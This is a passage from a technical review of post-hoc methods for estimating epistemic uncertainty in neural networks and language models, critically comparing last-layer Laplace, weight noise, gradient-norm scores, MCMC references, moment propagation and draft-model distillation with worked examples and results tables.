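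Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that "ignorance may be preferable to bias", which is good advice for someone who has to guess what a model was trained on. Their experiment is evidence only against using the wrong data, because a representative sample of the right data did better than the identity matrix on both measures. The identity matrix also ignores how often a fact appeared in training, as any fixed noise level does.

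### When would such a variance be legitimate?

A variance computed from data can measure epistemic uncertainty if the model learned from those data and the calculation measures how much uncertainty the data leave about something the model had to learn. The variance between inputs can be part of that calculation, as when it is divided by the number of observations to compute a standard error. It can also serve as a prior variance for an unknown value.

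A recent method for robots comes close to meeting these conditions. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same Gaussian process formula as GAPA, with a maximum variance of 1. The unknown function takes the internal representation of what the robot sees and the instruction it receives, and returns an output. The stored points come from the demonstrations on which they trained the robot's control model. Whenever they add demonstrations and retrain the model, they recompute the stored points with the new version, so the stored data continue to match the training data.

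They tested the score on ten simulated household tasks, mainly against scores based on the disagreement between two separately trained models. In each of 15 rounds, a selection procedure used the score to request five more demonstrations, and the model then trained on them. The success rate reached 65.7 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for random requests and 61.9 and 64.4 per cent for two of the disagreement scores. With only three runs of each, the differences between the uncertainty scores aren't reliable. However, the Gaussian process score took about one minute of computing per round, compared with about 44 minutes for the disagreement scores. With the Gaussian process score, the procedure also never requested a demonstration the model already had, because the variance at a stored point is close to zero.

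Keller and colleagues say the score measures coverage, meaning how well the training demonstrations surround a new situation. The formula uses only the demonstrations' inputs, not their actions, so a situation doesn't get a higher score just because it has several valid actions. This is an advantage in the ambiguity test. But coverage measures ignorance only if the right action changes at a similar rate everywhere. Where a small change in the scene requires a different movement, the model needs more demonstrations to learn the task, and the formula doesn't account for this.

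Counting the demonstrations for each task, a much simpler measure of coverage, did at least as well at the level of whole tasks. The count had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's failure on a task, compared with 0.77 for the task's average Gaussian process score and 0.75 for its average on the best disagreement score. The count requires knowing which task a situation belongs to, so it can't replace the score on new tasks, but its result shows that doing well in this comparison depends mostly on knowing which tasks were in the training data.

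Within a task, where the count doesn't help, the Gaussian process score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.57, or 0.61 for a version that uses a later layer. Disagreement between two models gave 0.55. These AUROCs are low partly because chance had a large effect on the outcomes. After ten rounds of random requests, 44 per cent of the variation in success was between repeated attempts at the same starting situation, which no score computed in advance could predict.

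Doing the same for a large language model would be difficult. The robot's model learned these tasks from about 1,500 demonstrations, whose starting situations fit into one small matrix, while language models learn from trillions of tokens that their developers mostly keep private. Developers who fine-tune a language model have the fine-tuning data, but a score based on that data alone would treat anything outside it as unfamiliar, including facts the model learned thoroughly in pretraining. They can also use the fine-tuning data to compute the Laplace approximation properly, usually for only the network's last layer to keep the computation manageable.

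## Can perturbing only the last layer reveal what a model does not know?

The body of a network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row of weights for each possible output. Multiplying the two gives the logits $W\phi(x)$, the scores that a function called softmax converts into probabilities. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary has its own row. The last-layer Laplace approximation, as *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) defines it, keeps the features fixed and treats only $W$ as uncertain:

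1. Run the training data through the network and compute $H$, the curvature of the total loss with respect to $W$.
2. Add a Gaussian prior of strength $\lambda$ and invert the result to get the covariance $\Sigma=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
3. For a new input, compute the variance of a logit as $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$, using the part of $\Sigma$ that belongs to that logit's weights.

If the output is a single number with Gaussian noise, this is the exact posterior for the last layer. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method is then Bayesian linear regression on the features.

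### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose a network has two features and one numerical output, and that the noise and the prior for each weight both have a variance of 1. Of the training examples, 99 have the features (1, 0) and 3 have the features (0, 1). Each example adds $\phi\phi^\top$ to the curvature, so

$$H+\lambda I=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

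| Features of the new input | Variance | Variance with twice the data |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.143 |
| (1, 1) | 0.26 | 0.148 |

The variance is 25 times as high for the rare feature as for the common one. Unlike noise of a fixed size, it falls for both features with more data.

### Inputs that share features

The formula depends on the input only through $\phi$, so two inputs with the same features get the same score. Suppose the training text discusses one drug 10,000 times and never mentions another with a similar name, and the network maps questions about both to the same features. The network will then answer questions about the second drug as if they were about the first, with the same confidence and low variance. Other networks that fit the training text equally well might map the two drugs to different features and give different answers about the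 second, but the last-layer posterior misses this disagreement because it keeps the features fixed.

*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) raises this problem for fine-tuned language models. If fine-tuning maps different inputs to a narrow range of features, a Bayesian last layer can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The paper identifies low-rank adapters as a likely cause, because their changes to the weights often act in little more than one direction. This evidence is indirect, since those changes are added to a full-size pretrained matrix, which can still keep inputs apart. The proposed remedy forces the adapter to use several perpendicular directions during training, so it isn't post hoc.

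A further limitation applies to language models because they have far more outputs than features. Llama-3.2-3B computes about 128,000 logits from 3,072 features. Barring a coincidence in the weights, the full list of token probabilities therefore determines the features. Any score computed from the features is then a function of those probabilities, and Tomov and colleagues proved that no function of a single answer distribution can recover the KL divergence. In practice, a last-layer score may still reflect small differences among thousands of unlikely tokens, even though these differences barely affect entropy.

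### Plain noise on the output matrix

The cheapest way to perturb the last layer skips the curvature and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every entry of $W$. As with the weight noise that Zhang and colleagues add to attention layers, the resulting variance depends on the input only through the length of the vector that the layer receives. For every logit, it is

$$s^2\sum_i\phi_i^2=s^2\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

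Most language models also normalize the activations $h$ just before the output matrix, so the length of $\phi$ hardly varies. A common version divides them by their root mean square and multiplies each by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\phi_i=\frac{g_ih_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_jh_j^2}}.$$

If all $d$ gains equal $g$, the length is $g\sqrt d$ for every input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With 3,072 features and a gain of 1, the length is about 55.4. If the gains are unequal, the length varies somewhat, depending on whether the large activations fall on features with high or low gains.

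Let $\tau=s\lVert\phi\rVert$ be the resulting standard deviation of each logit, and $p_v$ the probability of token $v$ without noise. For small noise, the mutual information between the next token and the noisy weights is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{\tau^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_vp_v^2\Big)\text{ nats}.$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that two tokens drawn from the unperturbed model differ. The supposedly epistemic score is therefore the dispersion of the model's next-token distribution, multiplied by a nearly constant factor. An even split between two equally good drugs gets the same score as an even split between two hormones that the model can't choose between.

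With larger noise, the formula is more complicated, but the score still depends only on the logits and $\tau$. Noise in earlier layers at least measures the network's sensitivity, but only softmax comes after the output matrix.

### What curvature adds, and why it is hard to get

Unlike plain noise, curvature-based noise shrinks as the number of relevant training examples grows. Suppose $n$ training examples share one feature that no others have, and their answers split between two options in proportions $p$ and $1-p$, which the model has learned. Each example adds $p(1-p)$ to the curvature. Ignoring the prior, the variance of the log-odds is $1/(np(1-p))$, and the mutual information is about $1/(2n)$ nats, whatever the value of $p$. The table compares this mutual information with that from plain noise of size $\tau=0.1$.

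| Training examples | Answer probabilities | Plain noise (bits) | Curvature-based noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0036 | 0.0072 |
| 100 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0072 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0036 | 0.00007 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.00007 |

The effect of plain noise depends on the ambiguity of the question rather than the amount of data, while the reverse is true of curvature-based noise. In this ideal case, last-layer Laplace passes the data, ignorance and ambiguity tests. In real networks, the features of different inputs overlap, so the data for each fact can't be counted separately.

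The curvature is hard to compute for a large vocabulary. The output matrix of Llama-3.2-3B has about 394 million weights, so the full covariance would have about $1.6\times10^{17}$ entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) treats even an adapter for Llama-2-7B, with roughly 6 million parameters, as too large for a full curvature matrix. It uses either the last layer alone or a Kronecker factorization, which replaces the curvature of each layer with the product of a matrix for the layer's inputs and a matrix for its outputs. For the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the matrix for the outputs would still have about 16 billion entries and take up 66 gigabytes.

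Rare tokens also cause a statistical problem. At each position, a token's row gains curvature in proportion to $p_v(1-p_v)$. If a token has an average probability of one in a million, a million positions add about as much curvature as four positions where its probability is one half. That is far too little to determine 3,072 weights. Where the curvature is negligible compared with the prior, $\Sigma$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the variance is close to $\lVert\phi\rVert^2/\lambda$, as with plain noise. Bergna and colleagues found that their curvature estimate for Llama-3.2-3B was close to zero, and the resulting score did no better than chance.

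Last-layer Laplace can work well when the vocabulary is small. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to infer $a$ and $b$ from examples in the prompt and compute $ax+by$ modulo a fixed number. They varied the number of pairs $(a,b)$ in training from 32 to 512. The method's epistemic estimate fell sharply at 256 pairs, where the model also began to solve problems with unseen pairs. Another method, which treats all the weights as uncertain, showed the same drop.

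The score did less well when Qchohi and Rossi replaced some answers in the prompt with random numbers. This does not change the weights, which hold what the model learned in training, but the epistemic estimate still rose along with the aleatoric one. The rise was larger for last-layer Laplace than for the method that covers all the weights.

### Is the last layer enough?

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, argue that leaving out the earlier layers loses nothing. They compare using only the last layer with full linearization, which approximates the network as a linear function of all its parameters near their trained values. In full linearization, the gradient of the output with respect to every parameter replaces the feature vector.

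Their theoretical comparison uses the marginal likelihood, the probability a Bayesian model assigns to the training labels, averaged over its prior. They work with its negative logarithm, the free energy, so lower is better. They use random matrix theory to calculate the free energy per training example for a single-output network with random weights, as the number of examples and the layer widths grow in a fixed ratio. The labels are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution.

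The free energy per example can't go below $(1+\ln2\pi)/2\approx1.42$. With a suitable prior, both last-layer and full linearization reach this limit when the network's width is much larger than the number of examples. When the examples greatly outnumber the width, only full linearization can reach it, and the last-layer model's free energy grows without bound as the assumed label noise goes to zero. So for random networks, the last layer fits as well as full linearization unless there is far more data than width.

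That exception is common in practice. Wilson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 final features and 1.28 million training images, or about 626 images per feature. A language model with 3,072 features and a trillion training tokens would have over 300 million tokens per feature.

They reply that the gap disappears with training. In small trained networks, the last-layer model ended up with the lower free energy, on synthetic data as well as on several real datasets. But this comparison favours the last layer for a reason unrelated to accuracy. They centre both models on the trained network's predictions, so once the network fits its labels, the part of the free energy that measures errors vanishes. Apart from constants, what remains is

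$$\tfrac12\log\det(K+\lambda\tau_0 I),$$

where $K$ contains the prior covariances between the outputs for the training inputs and $\tau_0$ is the assumed label noise. This term is smaller when the prior is less uncertain. Full linearization adds the earlier layers' contribution to $K$, so with the same prior strength its term can't be the smaller one. A method that expressed no uncertainty at all would do better still.

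The theory also explains little about what a trained network has learned, because it assumes random labels, which leave nothing to learn. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions keep them from connecting the theory directly to trained networks on realistic data. They cite a result that training barely changes the relevant matrices in some two-layer networks, but that result requires small steps of plain gradient descent, which isn't how developers train language models.

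The experiments are better evidence. Neither version of linearization was consistently better on nine regression datasets and four image classification tasks. To avoid computing the curvature, Wilson and colleagues randomly perturb the weights and then train them to match the desired outputs on the training data. For classifiers, these are the original network's outputs. Training removes the noise in weight directions that affect the outputs on the training data and leaves it in the others. Because the method assumes no label noise, training to convergence would remove the noise as completely from a direction that affects one example as from a direction that affects 10,000. They suggest stopping early, which leaves more noise in directions that affect the outputs only weakly.

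They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC below measures how well the variance of the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones over five runs.

| | AUROC | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer only | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

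Wilson and colleagues describe the AUROCs as statistically indistinguishable, and the savings are large. But with only five runs, the true advantage of using all layers could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.05. The classifier has only two outputs, so the experiment doesn't test the difficulties of a large vocabulary. The table compares only these two methods, so we can't tell how much either variance adds to the classifier's ordinary confidence.

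Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty seems to come from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Their experiments support the narrower claim that slightly perturbing the earlier layers of one trained network adds little to error detection. They don't show how much uncertainty remains about which features the network should have learned.

### Do the earlier layers matter after all?

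Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, take the opposite view, that a Bayesian last layer underestimates epistemic uncertainty because it ignores the earlier layers. Their method fits a matrix $A$ that predicts the gradients for the earlier layers from the final features. With $\Phi$ for the training features and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, the new variance is

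$$\phi^\top\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi+(I+A^\top A)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\phi.$$

Setting $A$ to zero gives the ordinary last-layer formula, so the method only widens the prior. If $I+A^\top A$ had diagonal entries 1 and 9 in the two-feature example, the variance would stay at 0.01 for the common feature and rise from 0.25 to 0.32 for the rare one. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the variance never falls, but a higher variance doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking of inputs. The formula still depends only on $\phi$, so inputs with the same final features get the same score.

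In their tests, the wider prior raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96 when a network trained on red wines had to recognise white wines as unfamiliar. In a task where the program had to explore uncertain options to find a rare high reward, it more than halved the reward the program missed in the hardest setting. But a method that learns a distribution for only the last layer during training did nearly as well on both, with an AUROC of 0.95 on the wines. The improvement therefore doesn't require uncertainty about the earlier layers, which makes these results easier to reconcile with those of Wilson and colleagues.

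Direct comparisons of last-layer and full-network Laplace have given mixed results. Bergna and colleagues tested small networks trained on pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs. With Kronecker factors, the AUROC for detecting the digits by mutual information was 0.970 for the full network and 0.717 for the last layer. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the last layer detected unfamiliar pictures better, at 0.894 compared with 0.855 for the full network.

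Earlier studies of dropout also disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Brosse and colleagues with showing that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit of full-network dropout or an ensemble. But *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) found this gap with full-network dropout only on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, and left the comparison with deep ensembles to future work. The paper measured the average error rate as a classifier answers a growing share of questions, starting with those it is most confident about. The table gives this average relative to the unmodified network's, so lower is better.

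| Dataset | Last-layer dropout | Full-network dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

On the two photograph datasets, last-layer dropout did better than full-network dropout but hardly improved on the network's ordinary confidence. The average of the sampled probabilities also ranked errors better than their disagreement did. Brosse and colleagues suggest that varying the features is informative on an easy task like MNIST because many different features can solve it, whereas on harder tasks small changes mostly make the features worse.

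Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provide the stronger evidence that last-layer dropout falls short. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, they tested the methods on inputs that differed from the training data. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures. Last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions than full-network dropout on altered and unfamiliar inputs, and it did worse than the unmodified network on distorted photographs.

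The same happened with text. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested it with posts on ten other topics or sentences from an unrelated collection mixed in. Last-layer dropout gave more confident wrong answers than the unmodified network, especially on the unrelated sentences, while the ensemble clearly did best. Each network in an ensemble learns its own features, so one network may distinguish two inputs that have the same features in another. Perturbing only the last layer of a single network can't produce this disagreement.

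## How closely do cheap estimates track a real Bayesian posterior?

The most direct way to test whether a score approximates epistemic uncertainty is to compute the exact posterior on a problem small enough to allow it, then compare the score with the posterior's variance for each input. Testing how well the score detects errors isn't enough, because even an exact posterior may show no epistemic uncertainty on an input the model gets wrong.

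Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes random steps between parameter settings, following rules that ensure a long enough run visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The visited settings serve as a sample from the posterior, and the variance of their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes too much computation to use on large models. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version that uses gradients to take longer steps, to a 20-layer image classifier. Each new parameter setting took about 70,000 passes over some 41,000 training images. Three runs of 290 settings each needed about 61 million passes, spread over 512 specialised processors. Nobody could make that many passes over the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model,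 so the direct evidence comes from small networks.

### The squared gradient norm

Grünefeld and colleagues applied this test to their own score. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an answer, and $\theta^*$ the trained parameters. The gradient $g$ contains the rate at which the probability changes with each parameter. Close to the trained parameters,

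$$p(\theta)\approx p(\theta^*)+g^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

Only the second term varies, so if the posterior has covariance $\Sigma$, the epistemic variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p(\theta)]\approx g^\top\Sigma\,g\approx g^\top I\,g=\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The last step replaces $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer this to using a covariance from a substitute corpus, for the reasons given earlier. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty as $p(1-p)$ at the trained parameters.

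The replacement can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters with posterior variances of 0.01 and 0.25, and two questions have the gradients below.

| Gradient | Squared norm | Variance with the true covariance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 0.17 | 0.040 |

The squared norm ranks the first question as more uncertain, but the posterior variance is eight times as high for the second, which depends on the parameter that the data did not determine.

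### What the small networks showed

Grünefeld and colleagues compared the squared norm with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on eight artificial problems. For five of them, the table also includes the Laplace approximation, which replaces the identity matrix with the curvature from the actual training data. Each number is a rank correlation with the MCMC variance, so 1 means that the method ranks all inputs in the same order as MCMC.

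| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.97 | |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.91 | |
| Several classes, concentric rings | 0.97 | |
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear regression | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On the rings, replacing the identity matrix with the proper curvature raised the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.46. The weak correlation therefore probably comes from the straight-line expansion around a single trained setting, which both methods use. In nonlinear regression, the identity matrix is clearly a problem. It implies equal variances in all directions, but the curvature was about 15,000 times as high in some directions as in others.

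The agreement in classification is weaker evidence than it looks. With two classes, the network computes log-odds $z$ and converts them to a probability, and the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$. Therefore

$$\lVert g\rVert^2=[p(1-p)]^2\,\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]\approx[p(1-p)]^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta[z].$$

Both quantities contain the factor $[p(1-p)]^2$, which is about 640 times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$. They can therefore rank inputs similarly even if $\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$ has little to do with the posterior variance of $z$. Grünefeld and colleagues make a related point in explaining why curvature adds so little in classification. A useful baseline would be the correlation obtained with $p(1-p)$ alone, which can be computed for any model without a gradient. Regression has no such factor, and the approximation failed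 there.

The shared factor also affects the ambiguity test, because it is largest when a model has learned that two answers are equally good. In a real posterior, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta[z]$ would be tiny after enough examples, which would offset the large factor. In the gradient norm, the factor is offset only if the gradient of $z$ happens to be small.

### Does the approximation improve with size?

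Grünefeld and colleagues argue that it does. They trained nine networks on the two-class rings problem, with the following rank correlations.

| Parameters | Rank correlation with MCMC |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.97 |
| 132 | 0.84 |
| 388 | 0.89 |
| 1,284 | 0.68 |
| 4,612 | 0.82 |
| 17,412 | 0.66 |
| 67,588 | 0.78 |
| 266,244 | 0.83 |
| 1,065,012 | 0.87 |

The correlation dips at middle model sizes and recovers to 0.87 at about a million parameters. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial problem, and the language models tested later are roughly a thousand to ten thousand times as large.

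They extended the comparison to 67 million parameters by using mean-field variational inference as the reference, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or above. This reference fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to each weight, so, like the identity matrix, it assumes no correlations between weights. With 4,000 training examples and 67 million weights, most of those distributions probably also stay close to the prior, which has the same width for every weight. The identity-matrix estimate would therefore be expected to agree closely with this reference even if the true posterior had correlated weights or unequal widths.

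The theoretical argument is that training data constrain the parameters of a large model in only a small share of directions. In the other directions, the posterior stays close to the prior, which usually has the same variance in every direction. The posterior covariance is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix in nearly all directions.

But the few remaining directions separate what is known from what is unknown. Suppose the data determine 1,000 directions out of a million, with a variance of 0.0001 in those and 1 in the others. A question whose gradient has length 1 has an epistemic variance of 0.0001 if the gradient lies within the determined directions, and 1 if it lies outside them. The squared norm is 1 in both cases, even though the identity matrix is correct for 99.9 per cent of the directions. So the argument also needs the premise that familiar questions have shorter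 gradients. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a result that ordinary training tends to shrink the gradients of the loss on training examples, which supports this premise but doesn't establish it for questions about facts.

### Four language models

To score a whole answer, Grünefeld and colleagues average its token probabilities and take the gradient of that average. They tested the score on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. They used a version of Llama 2 that others had already compressed, and compressed the other three models to 4 bits per parameter. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

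| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (squared gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The combined score did best on TruthfulQA, and P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, did best on TriviaQA. Most of the combined score's success came from its aleatoric part. Adding the epistemic part raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.027 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054), but the gain on TriviaQA was not statistically significant. The combined score takes about 0.1 seconds per answer, compared with 3 to 11 seconds for the alternatives.

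The epistemic score's AUROC differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, it was 0.60 for Llama 2 but 0.42 for Phi-4. On TruthfulQA, Phi-4 had the highest AUROC, at 0.63.

Grünefeld and colleagues also fitted a classifier on three of the models and tested it on the fourth. With the epistemic score alone, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, and dividing the score by the overall size of the parameters didn't help. They attribute the poor transfer to the posterior's unknown scale, which differs between models, and to a relationship between gradients and correctness that varies with the architecture.

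Scale alone can't explain this, because a logistic classifier with a single input either keeps or reverses the order of the scores, so multiplying one model's scores by a constant leaves its AUROC unchanged. For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.63 with a classifier fitted to Phi-4 and 0.37 with one fitted to the other three models. These add up to 1, as they would if the second classifier reversed the same ranking. The same happened with Llama 2 on TriviaQA, at 0.60 and 0.40. A measure of ignorance should be higher for wrong answers in every model. Pooling the models may partly explain the reversal. A model with larger gradients on every question may also be more accurate, which could make wrong answers score lower in the combined data even if they scored higher within each model.

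### Must wrong facts involve disagreement?

Grünefeld and colleagues conclude from the TriviaQA result that a model can make factual errors even when plausible parameter settings agree, because it may have memorised a distorted fact as firmly as a correct one. They think TruthfulQA is different because its questions set a popular falsehood against the truth, and some parameter settings may favour the falsehood while others favour the truth.

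The conclusion is possible, and the errors that stay the same across repeated samples make it plausible. But the experiment supports it only if the squared gradient norm still approximates the posterior variance in models of this size, which is in doubt. If the approximation fails, the score could miss real disagreement about rare facts.

Averaging gradients over tokens may also hide disagreement. If the gradients of an answer's $T$ tokens all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the squared norm of their average is $1/T$. A ten-token answer then scores one fifth as high as a two-token answer, regardless of the model's epistemic uncertainty. If only one token states the fact, averaging also dilutes that token's gradient with the others.

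The question-answering set-up was also hard for other methods. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 on TriviaQA, while Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 across their own models and question sets. The use of small, compressed models may have contributed to this. A better test of the conclusion would be to train several moderately sized language models on the same text from different random starting points and check whether they disagree more on the facts they get wrong.

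### Carrying uncertainty through many steps

A method can start from a reasonable posterior and still lose most of the uncertainty before the output. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in robot control models that turn random numbers into a planned movement over many small steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, and the program moves the plan a short way in that direction.

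Running the whole process with thousands of parameter settings would show how much the final movement varies, but is slow. Moment propagation instead runs the process once and updates a mean and a variance at every step. An earlier method of this kind, BayesDiff, treats the parameters at each step as independent of the plan those parameters have produced so far.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose uncertainty about the parameters shifts the velocity by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $T$ steps of length $1/T$. One parameter setting produces the same shift at every step, so the shifts add up to the full amount and the final variance is $\sigma^2$. If every step had a fresh, independent shift, the variance would be

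$$T\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

With 100 steps, 99 per cent of the variance would disappear. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's variance shrinks at this rate in general, under mild smoothness conditions. Their own method also tracks the covariance between the plan and the parameters, which prevents this shrinkage.

The tests compared BayesDiff with the new method on three simulated tasks: lifting an object, placing a can and fitting a square nut. The reference was the variance of movements under 6,000 parameter settings drawn from the posterior. BayesDiff recovered only 6 to 23 per cent of that variance, depending on the task, while the new method came within 0.2 per cent of it. BayesDiff also ranked situations less accurately, correctly identifying at most 40 per cent of the most and least uncertain ones, compared with 77 to 93 per cent for the new method.

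This is a convincing test of propagation, but not of the posterior, because the 6,000 settings came from a last-layer Laplace approximation, and the reference misses anything that approximation misses. In another experiment, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave a robot model increasingly vague instructions for ten tabletop tasks. With the ordinary last layer, the uncertainty hardly changed under any method, including those that draw whole parameter settings and need no propagation. When the last layer also received the model's internal representation of the images and the instruction, the uncertainty rose under all but one method. Vagueness is a form of ambiguity, though, so this increase doesn't show that the wider layer measures what the model didn't learn in training.

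The same calculation applies to text. A language model generates its answer token by token, and drawing new weight noise for each token treats the parameters used for successive tokens as independent. This gives a Bayesian reason to keep one draw for the whole answer, as several of the noise methods do.

### Small models as substitutes

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* reports one of the few comparisons with a reference at the scale of a language model. It uses draft models, which are small models that propose tokens for a large one to check and so speed up generation. Let $q_1,\dots,q_K$ be the drafts' probabilities for the next token, $\bar q$ their average, and $p_T$ the average prediction over the large model's posterior. The score is

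$$\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(q_k\|p_T)=\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(q_k\|\bar q)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\|p_T).$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is their joint distance from the large model. A further trained model stands in for $p_T$.

The large model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the drafts were six copies of Llama-3.2-3B trained on different portions of the large model's answers to GSM8K problems. The score's rank correlation with the reference was 0.917, and its typical error was 38 per cent lower than with untrained drafts. The drafts needed different training data, because drafts that differed only in their random starting points made almost the same predictions.

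However, the reference consisted of three copies of the large model with random low-rank noise in their weights. The comparison therefore shows that small models can predict where noise disturbs a large one. Even drafts that had not been fitted to the large model's answers had a correlation of 0.878. Noise tends to change a prediction most where several next tokens are plausible, and a small model can recognise many of those places. That would produce a high correlation even if the small model had no information about what the large model had failed to learn.

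The score also attributes the drafts' own uncertainty to the large model. If every draft splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the large model gives one of them 99 per cent, the second term is 2.3 bits, even if every plausible version of the large model would also give that token 99 per cent. Training the drafts made almost no difference to how well the score detected wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 with the weight-noise method of Zhang and colleagues. Drafts with 1 billion parameters reached 0.778 and used 42 per cent less computation than the weight-noise method.

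### Can the reference be wrong?

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) cautions that even MCMC samples only approximate the true posterior, though they are the best available way to inspect it. One check is to start several runs from different points and see whether they agree. For the image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues found good agreement on 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights had very different distributions in different runs.

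A network's weights can differ without changing its predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so a network with five units has 120 equivalent arrangements. If the network has more units than it needs, the contribution of one unit can also be split among several in infinitely many proportions. Rügamer proves that in this case the weights remain uncertain even with unlimited data, while the variance of the outputs vanishes. A single MCMC run almost always stays within one arrangement of the units, but this doesn't affect its predictions because every arrangement computes the same function.

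Rügamer counts the remaining uncertainty about weights as epistemic. This isn't useful for a score attached to answers, because learning which of two equivalent arrangements of weights is the right one would not improve any answer. Comparisons between a post hoc method and its reference should therefore use predictions rather than weights.

A more serious difficulty is that the reference value for epistemic uncertainty may depend on the prior even when the accuracy doesn't. Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on the width of the prior. They suggest that a wide prior favours very confident networks, and that averaging many of them still gives sensible probabilities. For some images, the probability of the correct label ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 across the sampled networks. Under the entropy decomposition, nearly all of that uncertainty would count as epistemic.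 With a prior that favours less confident networks, the average prediction could be similar, but more of the uncertainty would count as aleatoric.

A good posterior doesn't necessarily give good predictions on unusual inputs. On heavily distorted photographs, the MCMC average was less accurate than a single conventionally trained network.

### Too little uncertainty where there should be most

Many studies use ensembles as the reference because MCMC takes too much compute. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that the mutual information from ensembles can be lowest where one would expect it to be highest. They trained ten image classifiers on growing portions of CIFAR-10. Mutual information rose with more data up to about 1,000 images, and only then fell, as it should. In a second experiment with simpler networks, large models trained on few images had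 surprisingly little epistemic uncertainty. Dropout produced a similar pattern.

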